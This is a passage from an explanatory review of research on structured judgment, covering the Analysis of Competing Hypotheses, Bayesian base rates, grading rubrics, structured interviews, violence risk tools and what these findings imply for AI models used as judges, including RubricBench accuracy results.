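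Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, give a small example. The police want to know whether a graffiti suspect is a gang member or a street artist, and they have a background check and two informants. An analyst might fill in the matrix like this:

| Evidence | Gang member | Street artist |
|---|---|---|
| Background check: "likely" a street artist | Very inconsistent: 2 | Very consistent: 0 |
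| Informant of unknown reliability: a street artist | Inconsistent: 0.5 | Consistent: 0 |
| Completely reliable informant: a gang member | Very consistent: 0 | Very inconsistent: 4 |
| Total against | 2.5 | 4 |

In this version of ACH, the points depend on how reliable and relevant the analyst thinks the evidence is. A hypothesis loses 4 points for "very inconsistent" evidence if reliability and relevance are both high, and 1 point if both are low. Consistent evidence adds no points. The gang member hypothesis loses fewer points, so it wins.

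### Where the scoring departs from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With two hypotheses it is easiest to use odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose the two hypotheses about the suspect start out equally likely, and the background check favors street artist by 3 to 1. The first informant is right 55% of the time and points to street artist, which gives a ratio of 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. The second is right 95% of the time but points to gang member, so the ratio is 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. The odds that the suspect is a street artist are then 1 × 3 × 1.22 × 0.053 = 0.19, a probability of 16%. The suspect is probably a gang member, which was also the result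 of using ACH.

Now suppose that only one graffiti suspect in 20 belongs to a gang, a starting share that statisticians call a *base rate*. The odds in favor of street artist begin at 19 to 1 and end at about 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%, so street artist is now the more likely answer. The ACH totals are still 2.5 and 4. An analyst could add the base rate to the matrix as another row, but none of the eight steps calls for it. Leaving out base rates does little harm when the hypotheses start out about equally likely, but otherwise it can produce the wrong answer even if every rating in the matrix is sensible.

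ACH also departs from Bayes' theorem by giving no credit for supporting evidence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe a hypothesis that four pieces of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts. ACH ranks it below a rival with almost no support and one piece of evidence mildly against it. They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves, but one contrary report will seldom settle a question such as whether Iran is building a nuclear weapon.

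In another of their examples, the rating scale leads three analysts who agree about the evidence to different conclusions. All three think that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B. They each give 1 point to every piece against A. They differ only in how readily they give 2 points instead of 1, so their totals against B are 6, 5 and 3. Since the total against A is always 5, the first analyst favors A, the second has a tie and the third favors B.

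Bayes' theorem also requires its users to consider whether two pieces of evidence are really one. If two informants heard the same rumor, the second adds little to the first. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment they ran with a colleague, where people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

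### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day of ACH training and then solve a problem using ACH. The other half solved the same problem however they liked and took the training later.

In the problem, a captured man belongs to one of four fictional tribes, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts had 12 facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and they knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives him a 46% chance of being a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

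The correct answer depends on the base rates. If the tribes were equally common, the 12 facts would slightly favor the Acanda, at 36% to the Conda's 33%. But the Conda are six times as numerous as the Acanda, the smallest tribe, so an analyst who weighed all the facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would choose the wrong tribe.

Two papers report results from this one experiment. Mandel and colleagues analyzed the probabilities that the analysts gave at the end. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the analysts' written work, and a footnote confirms that these were the same 50 people. The table combines the two papers. Some rows have fewer than 25 people in the second group because some people's notes were too incomplete to judge.

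| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | .68 | .17 |
| Listed all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how the conclusion would change with different assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
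| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The ACH group's larger error could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that ACH made analysts less accurate. But it gives no sign that ACH helped. Both groups did much worse than someone who answered 25% for every tribe, whose average error would have been about 0.13.

ACH helped analysts see which facts were useful, but this didn't make them more accurate. Among the analysts without a set technique, those who judged the facts well also tended to give better probabilities, but in the ACH group there was almost no such connection. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working through the matrix row by row drew attention to each piece of evidence, but that the crude adding-up rule then made poor use of what the analysts had noticed. Twenty of the 25 ACH users ended with a tie between at least two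 tribes.

A defender of ACH could object that hardly anyone in the experiment used it properly. Only five of the 25 trained analysts counted just the evidence against each tribe, as step 5 requires, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. Only one applied the rating scale consistently to all the facts. So the experiment tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, and Heuer's own version might do better or worse. But the rule in step 5 is the hardest to justify, and an agency deciding whether to keep the training needs to know how well ACH works as people use it.

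Across both groups, four of the five analysts who consistently applied their scoring rule chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who didn't apply it consistently. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result fits Dawes's view that applying a standard unevenly is itself a source of error.

### Correcting the estimates afterward

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers afterward. The probabilities for the four tribes should add up to 1, but in both groups they added up to far more. The researchers replaced each analyst's set of answers with the closest set that did add up to 1. For example, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, so each number drops by 0.05.

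This correction cut the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below its original level. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts. The correction also removed nearly all the difference between the ACH group and the others.

These gains are real but less impressive than they sound, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by about as much. Averaging pulls extreme numbers toward the middle, which in this problem was a fairly good answer. An analyst who repeated the four base rates would have had an error of about 0.10, almost as low as that of the 50 analysts' averaged answers. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it didn't do for random answers, so the analysts evidently knew something that the scatter in their individual answers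 had hidden.

These results come from one problem with one set of correct probabilities, so the percentages may not apply to others. Still, the eight steps did not improve accuracy, whereas the corrections did, without any training.

### Tests with other people and other problems

Before the British experiment, the evidence was limited and mixed. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report, describes a 2000 study of military analysts in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in the other. In a later experiment with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias among those with no experience of intelligence work but not among those with experience, who had shown less bias to begin with.

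Critics could call the tribe problem unrealistic, since analysts rarely receive exact, reliable percentages. So Karvetski and Mandel wrote six graffiti cases like the one above, with vague words such as "likely" and informants of varying quality, and gave them to 227 Canadian university graduates. About half used ACH. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with Bayes' theorem, given that person's own reading of the evidence. The ACH group did no better on any of these checks.

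The six cases formed three pairs. The two cases in a pair were identical except that "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped, so a consistent person would have swapped their probabilities too. People's probabilities missed this standard by an average of 22 percentage points in the ACH group and 18 in the other group. The difference is small and of borderline statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what the agencies expected. It is also a problem for skeptics who think that procedures reliably produce agreement, because ACH did not make even the same person's answers agree with each other.

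Other researchers have tested whether ACH reduces bias and found no effect. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which people worked through an intelligence scenario. ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order of the evidence. In an experiment with 191 law students, those who had learned ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias gave similar estimates of a suspect's guilt, though only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

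Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested the matrix on its own in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024). They gave 161 university staff and students the same evidence in one of three layouts, and designed the problem so that anyone who looked only at supporting evidence would choose a particular hypothesis. Of the people using Heuer's layout, which puts the hypotheses in columns, 62% chose it, compared with 67% of those given plain text. Only 39% chose it when the matrix was turned on its side, with the evidence for each hypothesis along a row. The layout of a form can evidently change how people reason, and Heuer's worked less well than the rotated version.

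The same paper casts doubt on whether analysts need a procedure to correct one-sided reasoning. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% only on contrary evidence.

The latest test of ACH concerns expert testimony in court rather than intelligence analysis. Expert witnesses tend to favor the side that hires them. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested whether ACH would reduce this bias. They gave an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse to 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess the credibility of testimony. Each participant was told, at random, that they were working for the defense, the child's lawyer or the court. Half used ACH, and the others followed standard German practice, which already requires experts to consider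 alternative hypotheses but doesn't prescribe a matrix.

The researchers scored the evidence that each person called most important, from −1 if all of it undermined the child's statement to +1 if all of it supported the statement. Without ACH, the average was −0.80 for those working for the defense and −0.66 for those working for the child's lawyer. With ACH, the averages were −0.94 and −0.71. The gap between the two sides was no smaller with ACH, and ACH made no significant difference to how credible people found the allegation. The study shows only that the extra structure added no detectable benefit, because the comparison group was also following a procedure, though a looser one.

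Few of these studies measured accuracy against a known answer, and Mandel or Dhami worked on several of them. But the studies of law students and expert witnesses came from other teams and also found no benefit. If ACH has a large effect on judgment, researchers should have seen it by now, though they could have missed a small one.

### Trading one bias for another

Mandel and Tetlock, drawing on a 2018 paper they wrote with Chang and Berdini, offer two explanations for results like these. One is that agencies treat a bias as though it could run in only one direction. For example, they warn analysts about overconfidence but hardly mention underconfidence. If analysts say 70% for events that happen 80% of the time, and the warnings persuade them to say 60%, their bias doubles from 10 percentage points to 20. This could happen in practice, because research on actual intelligence forecasts has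 found that analysts tend to be underconfident.

ACH may do something similar by teaching an analyst who used to look only for supporting evidence to count only contrary evidence, which is just as one-sided. In the Dutch study, Dhami and colleagues changed how credible the evidence was and checked whether people changed their minds. Almost everyone who weighed both sides did, as did 73% of those who relied on supporting evidence, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence, as ACH requires. That last group had just nine people, none of whom had been told to reason that way, so the result is only suggestive. Mandel and Tetlock themselves present the idea that one bias replaces another as a hypothesis for agencies to test.

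The other explanation is noise. A technique with many steps gives analysts many small decisions on which they can differ. ACH doesn't define "consistent", for instance. One analyst may ask how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and another how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. These probabilities can be very different. Most gang members may be under 40, for example, but very few people under 40 are gang members. The version of ACH in a British defense handbook uses the first question and then has analysts add up the scores in each hypothesis's *favor*, which makes it a different method from Heuer's with the same name.

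The evidence that ACH adds noise is somewhat better than the evidence that it trades one bias for another. Only one of the 25 British analysts applied the ACH ratings consistently, compared with four of the nine others whose scoring the researchers could assess, and the graffiti experiment points the same way. Both results concern each person's own consistency and don't show how far different analysts who use ACH agree with one another.

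### What the defenders can show

Defenders of the techniques reply that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. Artner and colleagues explain that a written procedure lets readers see how an analyst reached a conclusion and try different assumptions. It also helps a team find exactly where its members disagree. These benefits would be good reasons to keep a procedure that left accuracy unchanged, but researchers have measured only some of them.

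The RAND team compared a small sample of American intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than the rest. The tribe experiment couldn't test for this because its problem named all four tribes, so nobody had to think of a hypothesis that others had missed. The RAND comparison was not an experiment, however, and analysts may have chosen the techniques when the question was already broad. The team also found that the logic behind the techniques was not always clear to the reader.

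As for transparency, the British analysts who used ACH left a fuller record. More of them listed all the facts, and far more checked how their conclusion would change if they had misread something. Yet nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. A supervisor who audited those nine matrices would have been checking reasoning that hadn't led to the conclusion. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose work could be checked reached conclusions that followed from it.

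The case for teamwork is mostly untested. In the one group study that Dhami and colleagues (2019) discuss, nine teams of three students all used a shared version of ACH, so there was nothing to compare it with. Confirmation bias persisted in every kind of team and was stronger in teams whose members started with similar beliefs.

Defenders can't point to a better record in practice either. The RAND team interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found that no agency routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its work. The agencies graded samples of their reports but did not try to assess whether the reports had turned out to be right.

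The best argument from ACH's defenders is that real intelligence problems are much messier than the ones in experiments. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should help with hard problems if it doesn't help with easy ones. But easy problems leave out some of the work ACH might help with, such as thinking of a neglected explanation or keeping track of hundreds of reports. This justifies testing ACH on harder problems, but not making it compulsory in the meantime.

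### Rubrics for human graders

ACH has so far improved accuracy little and has not clearly increased agreement. The evidence that procedures bring agreement comes mainly from education. In 2007 Jonsson and Svingby reviewed the research on scoring rubrics and concluded that rubrics make grading more reliable. The gains were greatest when a rubric listed separate criteria for a specific task and graders also had sample answers or training. But they did not find that rubrics alone made grades more valid.

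In *SoK*, a review of how people and AI systems grade written answers in law, Nagl (2026) reports how much graders differ without a prescribed procedure. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and the reliability of a single professor's grades was .58, where 1 would be perfect. On a German practice exam graded from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average, even though every grader had a model solution.

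A points scheme reduces disagreement between graders. On another German exam, grades were spread over 5.25 points in a group without a scheme and 2.94 points in a group with one. Some disagreement remains because graders differ in how strict they are and read the same criteria differently. The comparison also does not show that the grades moved closer to what the answers deserved.

Averaging grades can achieve similar gains without a rubric. In the 1968 study, the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of .96. Few universities can afford 17 graders per essay, but the result shows that much of the disagreement was noise.

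Agreement can also rise because a rubric discards information. If one grader gives an answer 9 points out of 18 and another gives it 14, they disagree by 5 points. If the form allows only "pass" or "fail", they can agree completely, but they no longer record how good the answer is. Nagl makes this point about coarse labels and adds that two graders' marks can correlate perfectly even if one grader is always three points too high. That error wouldn't affect a ranking, but it could affect who passes.

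In most of this research, nobody knows the right grade. One recent test came closer by using prompts to produce AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When practicing attorneys compared the answers in pairs, their judgments had a correlation of .91 with the intended order. The correlation was only .15 when attorneys scored the answers with rubrics, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

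This is the most striking result against rubrics, but two limitations make it less conclusive. Nobody had first checked these rubrics against graded answers, so they may just have been poor. The prompts also made the better answers better in every respect, which makes the difference easy to see at a glance. Real answers are often strong on one issue and weak on another, and a list of criteria should be more useful for judging those.

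The skeptics' evidence is consistent with Grove's meta-analysis, in which formulas usually matched or beat clinicians. Researchers in those studies could compare each formula's predictions with what happened, which would have exposed a bad formula, but most rubrics are never tested this way.

### Predictions for AI judges

If the skeptics are right, giving AI judges fixed reasoning steps will do more to make their verdicts alike than to bring them closer to a trusted reference. If the steps leave important terms undefined, the verdicts may not even become more alike. Some judges will also write out the required steps and then give a verdict that doesn't follow from them, as nine of the British analysts did.

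AI judges may well follow instructions more faithfully than people do. That would remove some of the noise, but they would also apply a bad rule without exception. In the tribe problem, if their shared instructions led AI judges to weigh the 12 facts perfectly but leave out the base rates, they would all choose the Acanda every time. That answer has an 8% chance of being right, and averaging their verdicts would not change it.

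Skeptics would also expect corrections made after the verdict to improve accuracy more than a prescribed reasoning procedure that costs as much to run. Such corrections include averaging several verdicts reached without a prescribed procedure and adjusting for a judge's known tendency to score too high.

Followers of Meehl and Dawes could accept all of this, but they disagree with the skeptics about fixed criteria and combination rules, which skeptics expect mainly to make judges' verdicts more alike. To settle the question, researchers have to measure agreement and accuracy on the same cases and compare the procedure with an average of several verdicts given without it. Otherwise they may credit the procedure with an improvement they could have gotten by asking the same judge three times and averaging the answers.

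## The case for structuring only part of a judgment

Supporters of the middle position would prescribe what evaluators look at but leave most of the reasoning to them. Evaluators would assess each criterion separately and only then judge the case as a whole.

The idea goes back to 1956, when Daniel Kahneman was serving in the Israeli Army. Interviewers there gave each recruit one overall rating, which predicted performance poorly. Kahneman replaced it with separate scores for six qualities, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better. Interviewers also made an intuitive rating after scoring the six qualities. This rating was useful too, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

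### The mediating assessments protocol

More than sixty years later, Kahneman and two professors, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, turned this experience into a procedure for company boards and investors. They described it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) and called it the *mediating assessments protocol* because its separate ratings come between the facts and the decision.

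They argue that people making a complicated decision, like an interviewer who has taken a liking to a candidate, form an impression early, often on little evidence, and revise it too slowly. The impression also makes the facts seem more consistent than they are, and it can depend on things that shouldn't count, such as a candidate's height. Kahneman said in an interview quoted in the NZ Herald that an essential purpose of the protocol is "to delay intuition".

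A company that is thinking of buying a rival would go through these steps:

1. List a handful of things that the decision depends on, and put any make-or-break question first.
2. Study each one separately and end each chapter of the report with a rating. The rating says how strongly the evidence in that chapter argues for or against the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is.
3. At the board meeting, take the chapters in order. Members consider each rating individually, then as a group, and accept or change it. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole.
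4. Display all the ratings together, discuss the whole deal, and vote.

The board departs from this order only if it discovers something that kills the deal, such as accounting fraud.

Suppose a bakery chain uses a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for):

| Assessment | Deal team's rating | Board's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden liabilities (make-or-break) | +1 | +1 |
| Extra sales | +2 | +1 |
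| Cost savings | +3 | +3 |
| Quality of the rival's managers | +1 | +1 |
| Fit between the two companies' cultures | −2 | −2 |
| Average | +1.0 | +0.8 |

An equal-weight formula would favor the deal. But with the ratings side by side, a board member notices that the savings depend on merging two workforces that would probably clash. If the savings rating drops to 0, the average falls to +0.2, and the board votes no. The formula would not account for this because it adds up the savings and the culture clash as if they were unrelated.

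Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights partly to leave room for such connections. They also say that executives reject fixed weights because the weights make decisions mechanical. This objection may be a good reason to expect a formula to fail in a boardroom, but it doesn't show that the board's judgment is more accurate.

Keeping the ratings independent has a statistical benefit. Suppose someone gives six ratings, each with 10 points of noise. If the errors are unrelated, the noise in their average is 10/√6 = 4.1 points. But if an impressive product demonstration makes the evaluator too generous about everything, the errors move together. When the errors in *k* ratings have a correlation of *r* with one another, the noise in the average is

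10 × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*)

When the errors in six ratings have a correlation of .5, the average still has 7.6 points of noise. Averaging then removes about a quarter of the noise, compared with well over half when the errors are unrelated.

There is almost no direct evidence for the protocol. The main example in the MIT Sloan Management Review article is a venture capital firm referred to as "VC Co." The firm ranks the founders of each start-up against dozens of founders it already knows, and it bans any summary of the case for investing until the committee has reviewed every rating. People at the firm said the protocol saved time and pointed to several investments where they believed it had led to a better decision. Kahneman and his co-authors acknowledge that measuring the protocol's effects will take years.

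The rest of the support for the protocol comes from research on hiring. The Israeli result only partly supports it, because the best predictions there included the average of the six scores, which the protocol leaves out.

### Structured job interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer talks with a candidate and forms an overall opinion. In a structured interview, the employer decides beforehand which qualities matter and what to ask about them, and the interviewer rates the candidate on each quality using a set scale.

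Psychologists judge a job interview by how well its ratings correlate with later performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put the correlation at .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones. Squaring these correlations shows that structured interviews account for about 18% of the variation in performance and unstructured ones for about 4%. Structured interviews had the highest correlation of all the hiring methods they compared, ahead of tests of job knowledge (.40) and cognitive ability (.31).

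Both figures are lower than the .51 and .38 in an influential 1998 summary, largely because of differences in how researchers correct the raw correlations. Noise in supervisors' performance ratings weakens any correlation with them, so one correction is to divide the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For example, a raw correlation of .36 and a reliability of .60 give .36/√.60 = .46.

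The other correction allows for the narrow range of scores left after a company has rejected the weakest candidates. A narrower range lowers the correlation, as it did for Dawes's admissions committee. Earlier researchers had raised their figures for interviews by about 40% to make up for this, which Sackett and colleagues argue was far too much. Many of the studies had interviewed existing employees, whom the company had hired on other grounds, so the range of scores had hardly narrowed.

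The gap between the two kinds of interview nevertheless grew from .13 to .23, mainly because Sackett and colleagues added a newer meta-analysis. It found raw correlations of .36 for structured interviews and .13 for unstructured ones, compared with .28 and .21 in the older one. When they recalculated the results under different assumptions about the corrections, the gap stayed between .23 and .26.

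In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett's team later urged employers to consider how much the results vary as well as their average. The variation is large. By the team's original estimates, structured interviews should have a correlation above .18 in about nine out of ten settings, so some predict no better than a typical unstructured interview. For unstructured interviews, that lower limit is about zero.

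These figures don't show which part of the structure accounts for the difference. The newer meta-analysis had sorted interviews into four levels of structure, which Sackett and colleagues merged into two. Employers who ask everyone the same questions often also score each answer, so the effects of the two practices are hard to separate.

Other evidence suggests that the questions, the separate scores and the formula all help. Hough and Oswald point out in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that, in the revised estimates, methods with content tailored to the job generally predict performance better, so what interviewers ask about probably matters a good deal. In the Israeli Army, intuitive ratings became useful once interviewers had scored the six qualities separately. Kuncel and colleagues found that a formula predicted job performance better than experts who had at least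 as much information. These findings don't show how much each part contributes, but an employer who copied only the questions and the scoring would probably lose some of the benefit.

### Structured professional judgment

Forensic psychologists have tested structuring only part of a judgment more directly. To assess whether someone is likely to be violent, they can use an actuarial tool or one for *structured professional judgment*. Both list the risk factors to rate, but structured professional judgment lets assessors use their own discretion to combine the ratings (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021, *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*).

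The HCR-20 is a widely used tool of the latter kind. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* lists the general steps of the approach. Assessors look for known risk factors and gather information, then consider which factors are relevant to the person being assessed. They explain the risk, plan how to manage it, and report their conclusions, often as a rating of low, moderate or high. The tool prescribes the order of the steps but very little of the reasoning. An assessor might decide, for example, that a man's drinking explains all his past violence and that his other risk factors hardly matter while he stays sober.

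The 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues supports the checklists more clearly than it supports the final judgment, because the scores that beat unstructured judgment were totals of the items. Research on the HCR-20 has the same problem. According to *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, 92% of the 191 studies of the tool's second version used item totals. Most of the evidence for the tool therefore comes from using it as a formula, which is not how assessors are supposed to use it.

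Studies of the final ratings are fewer but fairly encouraging. Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies, as described in Palo Alto University's overview, found that structured professional judgment predicted violence about as well as actuarial tools, particularly when researchers used the assessors' final ratings. Chevalier (2017) compared final ratings with total scores in 69 samples and found a statistically significant difference in only eight.

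Chevalier also asked whether the final rating added any information to the total score. Among people with the same total score, each step up in the final rating went with nearly twice the odds of reoffending. If the odds for someone rated "low" were 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, the odds for someone with the same total but the next rating up would be about 2 to 4, or 33%. Assessors had evidently noticed something useful that the total score didn't include.

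One reason for caution about this record is that designers of both kinds of risk tool have found their tools about twice as good at prediction as independent researchers have, according to the same overview. The two kinds also don't always predict equally well. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* describes a meta-analysis of 118 samples of people convicted of sexual offenses, in which actuarial tools predicted best, followed by structured professional judgment and then unstructured judgment.

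### Flexible support for analysts

The middle position also holds that evaluators shouldn't have to follow a script while they think. Researchers at Syracuse University and several other universities tested this in a study funded by an American intelligence research agency. They recruited American college graduates online and gave them invented problems to analyze. Some worked unaided, some followed a fixed series of steps similar to ACH but without the matrix, and the rest used TRACE, a tool the team had designed to support reasoning without imposing a sequence. The TRACE group produced the best reasoning.

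This is the most direct comparison of flexible and scripted reasoning, but the team graded the quality of people's reasoning, not whether their conclusions were right. Heuer preferred that kind of test because a well-reasoned estimate can still turn out wrong when circumstances change. However, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman write that the official standards for American intelligence analysis rest on the assumption that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. The British analysts who used ACH were better than their colleagues at judging which facts were useful, but they were no more accurate.

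The experiment also can't show that flexibility made TRACE succeed. TRACE may simply have been a better tool, and the people who built it also tested it. The result does show that good reasoning doesn't require a fixed sequence.

### Does the final judgment lose accuracy?

People who favor formulas can accept nearly all of the middle position, but they expect the overall impression in its last step to spoil good ratings.

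Their best evidence comes from *overrides*. Some actuarial tools let assessors change the risk level the formula gives, so researchers can run Meehl's test of experts who declare an exception. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. It measures accuracy by the *area under the curve*, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives .50.

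Assessors changed the formula's risk level for some people, and for those people the area under the curve fell from .674 to .593. Guessing would score .5, so the overrides removed nearly half of the formula's advantage over chance. In the meta-analysis of 118 samples, adjusting actuarial scores by judgment also tended to make them less accurate.

Part of this loss may have arisen because assessors raised some people's risk levels out of caution, and closer supervision then prevented the feared offenses. But this could explain so large a drop only if most overrides were of this kind, and the review found no sign that overrides improved prediction.

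Overrides lose accuracy while Chevalier's final ratings added to it, probably because the expert's impression was used differently in each case. An override replaces the formula's answer, including everything that was right about it. Chevalier's calculation kept the total score and added the final rating to it, much as the best predictions in the Israeli Army came from combining the average with the intuitive rating. An expert's overall impression can therefore be useful alongside the total score, even if it is a poor substitute for it.

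This is a problem for the mediating assessments protocol, in which the board makes the final decision by discussion and vote. The evidence from interviews and risk assessment suggests that the board would do better to record its overall impression as one more rating and average it with the others. In the bakery example, members would be somewhat less free to act on the clash between savings and culture, but also less free to talk themselves into a bad deal. Meehl allowed formulas to use human impressions, so he would have had no objection.

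### Is the gain only consistency?

*The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an excerpt from the book on noise that Kahneman wrote with Sibony and Cass Sunstein, says that they designed the method "with noise mitigation as a primary objective". Skeptics can quote this against the protocol. If all it does is make evaluators more alike, averaging several unstructured opinions might achieve as much.

A rough calculation suggests, however, that consistency is not the whole explanation for the success of structured interviews. In the standard theory of measurement, noise shrinks a rating's correlation with job performance by the square root of the rating's reliability. If structured and unstructured interviews measured the same thing and differed only in noise, then

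(.42 / .19)² = 4.9

so structured interviews would have to be nearly five times as reliable. Reliability can't exceed 1, which means that the reliability of unstructured interviews would have to be about .20 or lower. By comparison, the American law professors who graded essays without a scoring guide had a reliability of .58. Unless interviewers agree far less than those professors did, structured interviews must also be measuring something more relevant to the job. The correlations are averages over different jobs and studies, so this calculation can't settle the matter, but it does count against the claim that structure brings only consistency. It also fits Hough and Oswald's point about content. Skeptics could still say that the credit belongs to better questions.

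They have a stronger case against the idea that delaying an overall judgment protects it from bias. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) gave 308 people a fictional case about a man who had gone to prison for raping a colleague. Most of the participants had no experience of risk assessment. They all filled in a short actuarial scale and learned that it put the man's risk of reoffending below average. They then said how closely they would follow the scale in their own assessment.

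One group saw only the facts that the scale required. A second group also read irrelevant information about the case before filling in the scale, and a third read it afterward. There was strong evidence that the irrelevant information made people depart further from the scale. Delaying it didn't help. The data were about six times as likely if the delay had no benefit as if it had one.

The study measured how closely people stuck to the scale, not whether they predicted correctly, and it used a single case. Two other researchers questioned its validity in a published critique. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that the experiment was an initial test of one part of a longer procedure for reducing bias, which they still consider promising. The mediating assessments protocol also involves more than they tested, since evaluators must make several separate ratings before judging the whole. Even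 so, the result suggests that withholding irrelevant information from evaluators is safer than showing it to them late.

### What to expect from AI judges

If the middle position is right, the choice of criteria should affect an AI judge's accuracy more than instructions about how to think. Adding a missing criterion, or replacing a vague one, should bring verdicts closer to a trusted reference. A judge given only good criteria should do about as well as one also given a long script of reasoning steps.

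Checking the criteria independently should help too, and this is easier to arrange for an AI judge than for a person. An engineer can have an AI judge check each criterion in a fresh session, with no record of its other verdicts, while a board member can't forget an exciting product demonstration before rating the managers. If first impressions are a large source of error, separate sessions should be more accurate than one session that covers the whole list. The gain may be small if something in the answer itself causes the error. A confident style, for instance, could sway the judge in every session, and the errors would still be correlated.

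Evaluators who use the same criteria may still reach different overall verdicts. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a pilot study, AI models and human experts both used the third version of the HCR-20. The models emphasized facts from the person's history and often recommended more intensive measures, while the experts paid more attention to recent improvement. This difference suggests that an AI judge that is free to choose its final verdict may lean consistently in a direction its criteria don't mention, though it doesn't show whether the models or the experts would have predicted better.

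The middle position and the case for formulas also make different predictions about the final verdict. To test them, a researcher could have an AI judge check every criterion in a rubric and then give an overall score. The researcher would then compare the sum of the findings, the overall score, and the average of the two with a trusted reference. Meehl and Dawes would expect the sum to beat the overall score. Kahneman's experience with the recruits suggests that the average would beat both, because a judge might notice problems the rubric misses. For example, an answer about a feverish baby might contain all the right advice but put the warning signs where a worried parent would miss them.

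## Which parts of a procedure make AI judges more accurate

Researchers have tested the criteria, reasoning and combination rules in AI judges' procedures by changing only one part at a time and rerunning the same cases. The criteria have made by far the largest difference to accuracy. Such tests are much harder with doctors or intelligence analysts, who remember the cases they have already judged.

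### Criteria

The clearest test is *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same instruction, with one answer preferred by people. The AI judge has to pick the preferred answer, so guessing would be right half the time. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them into one list. Most of the final lists have four to six items.

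Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with criteria it had written itself from the instruction, and with the human-written criteria. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| AI judge | No rubric | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
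| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human criteria than with their own. Compared with having no rubric, using their own criteria raised accuracy by only 2 to 7 points, except for DeepSeek, which gained 19. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was more accurate with human criteria than Gemini-3-Pro was with its own.

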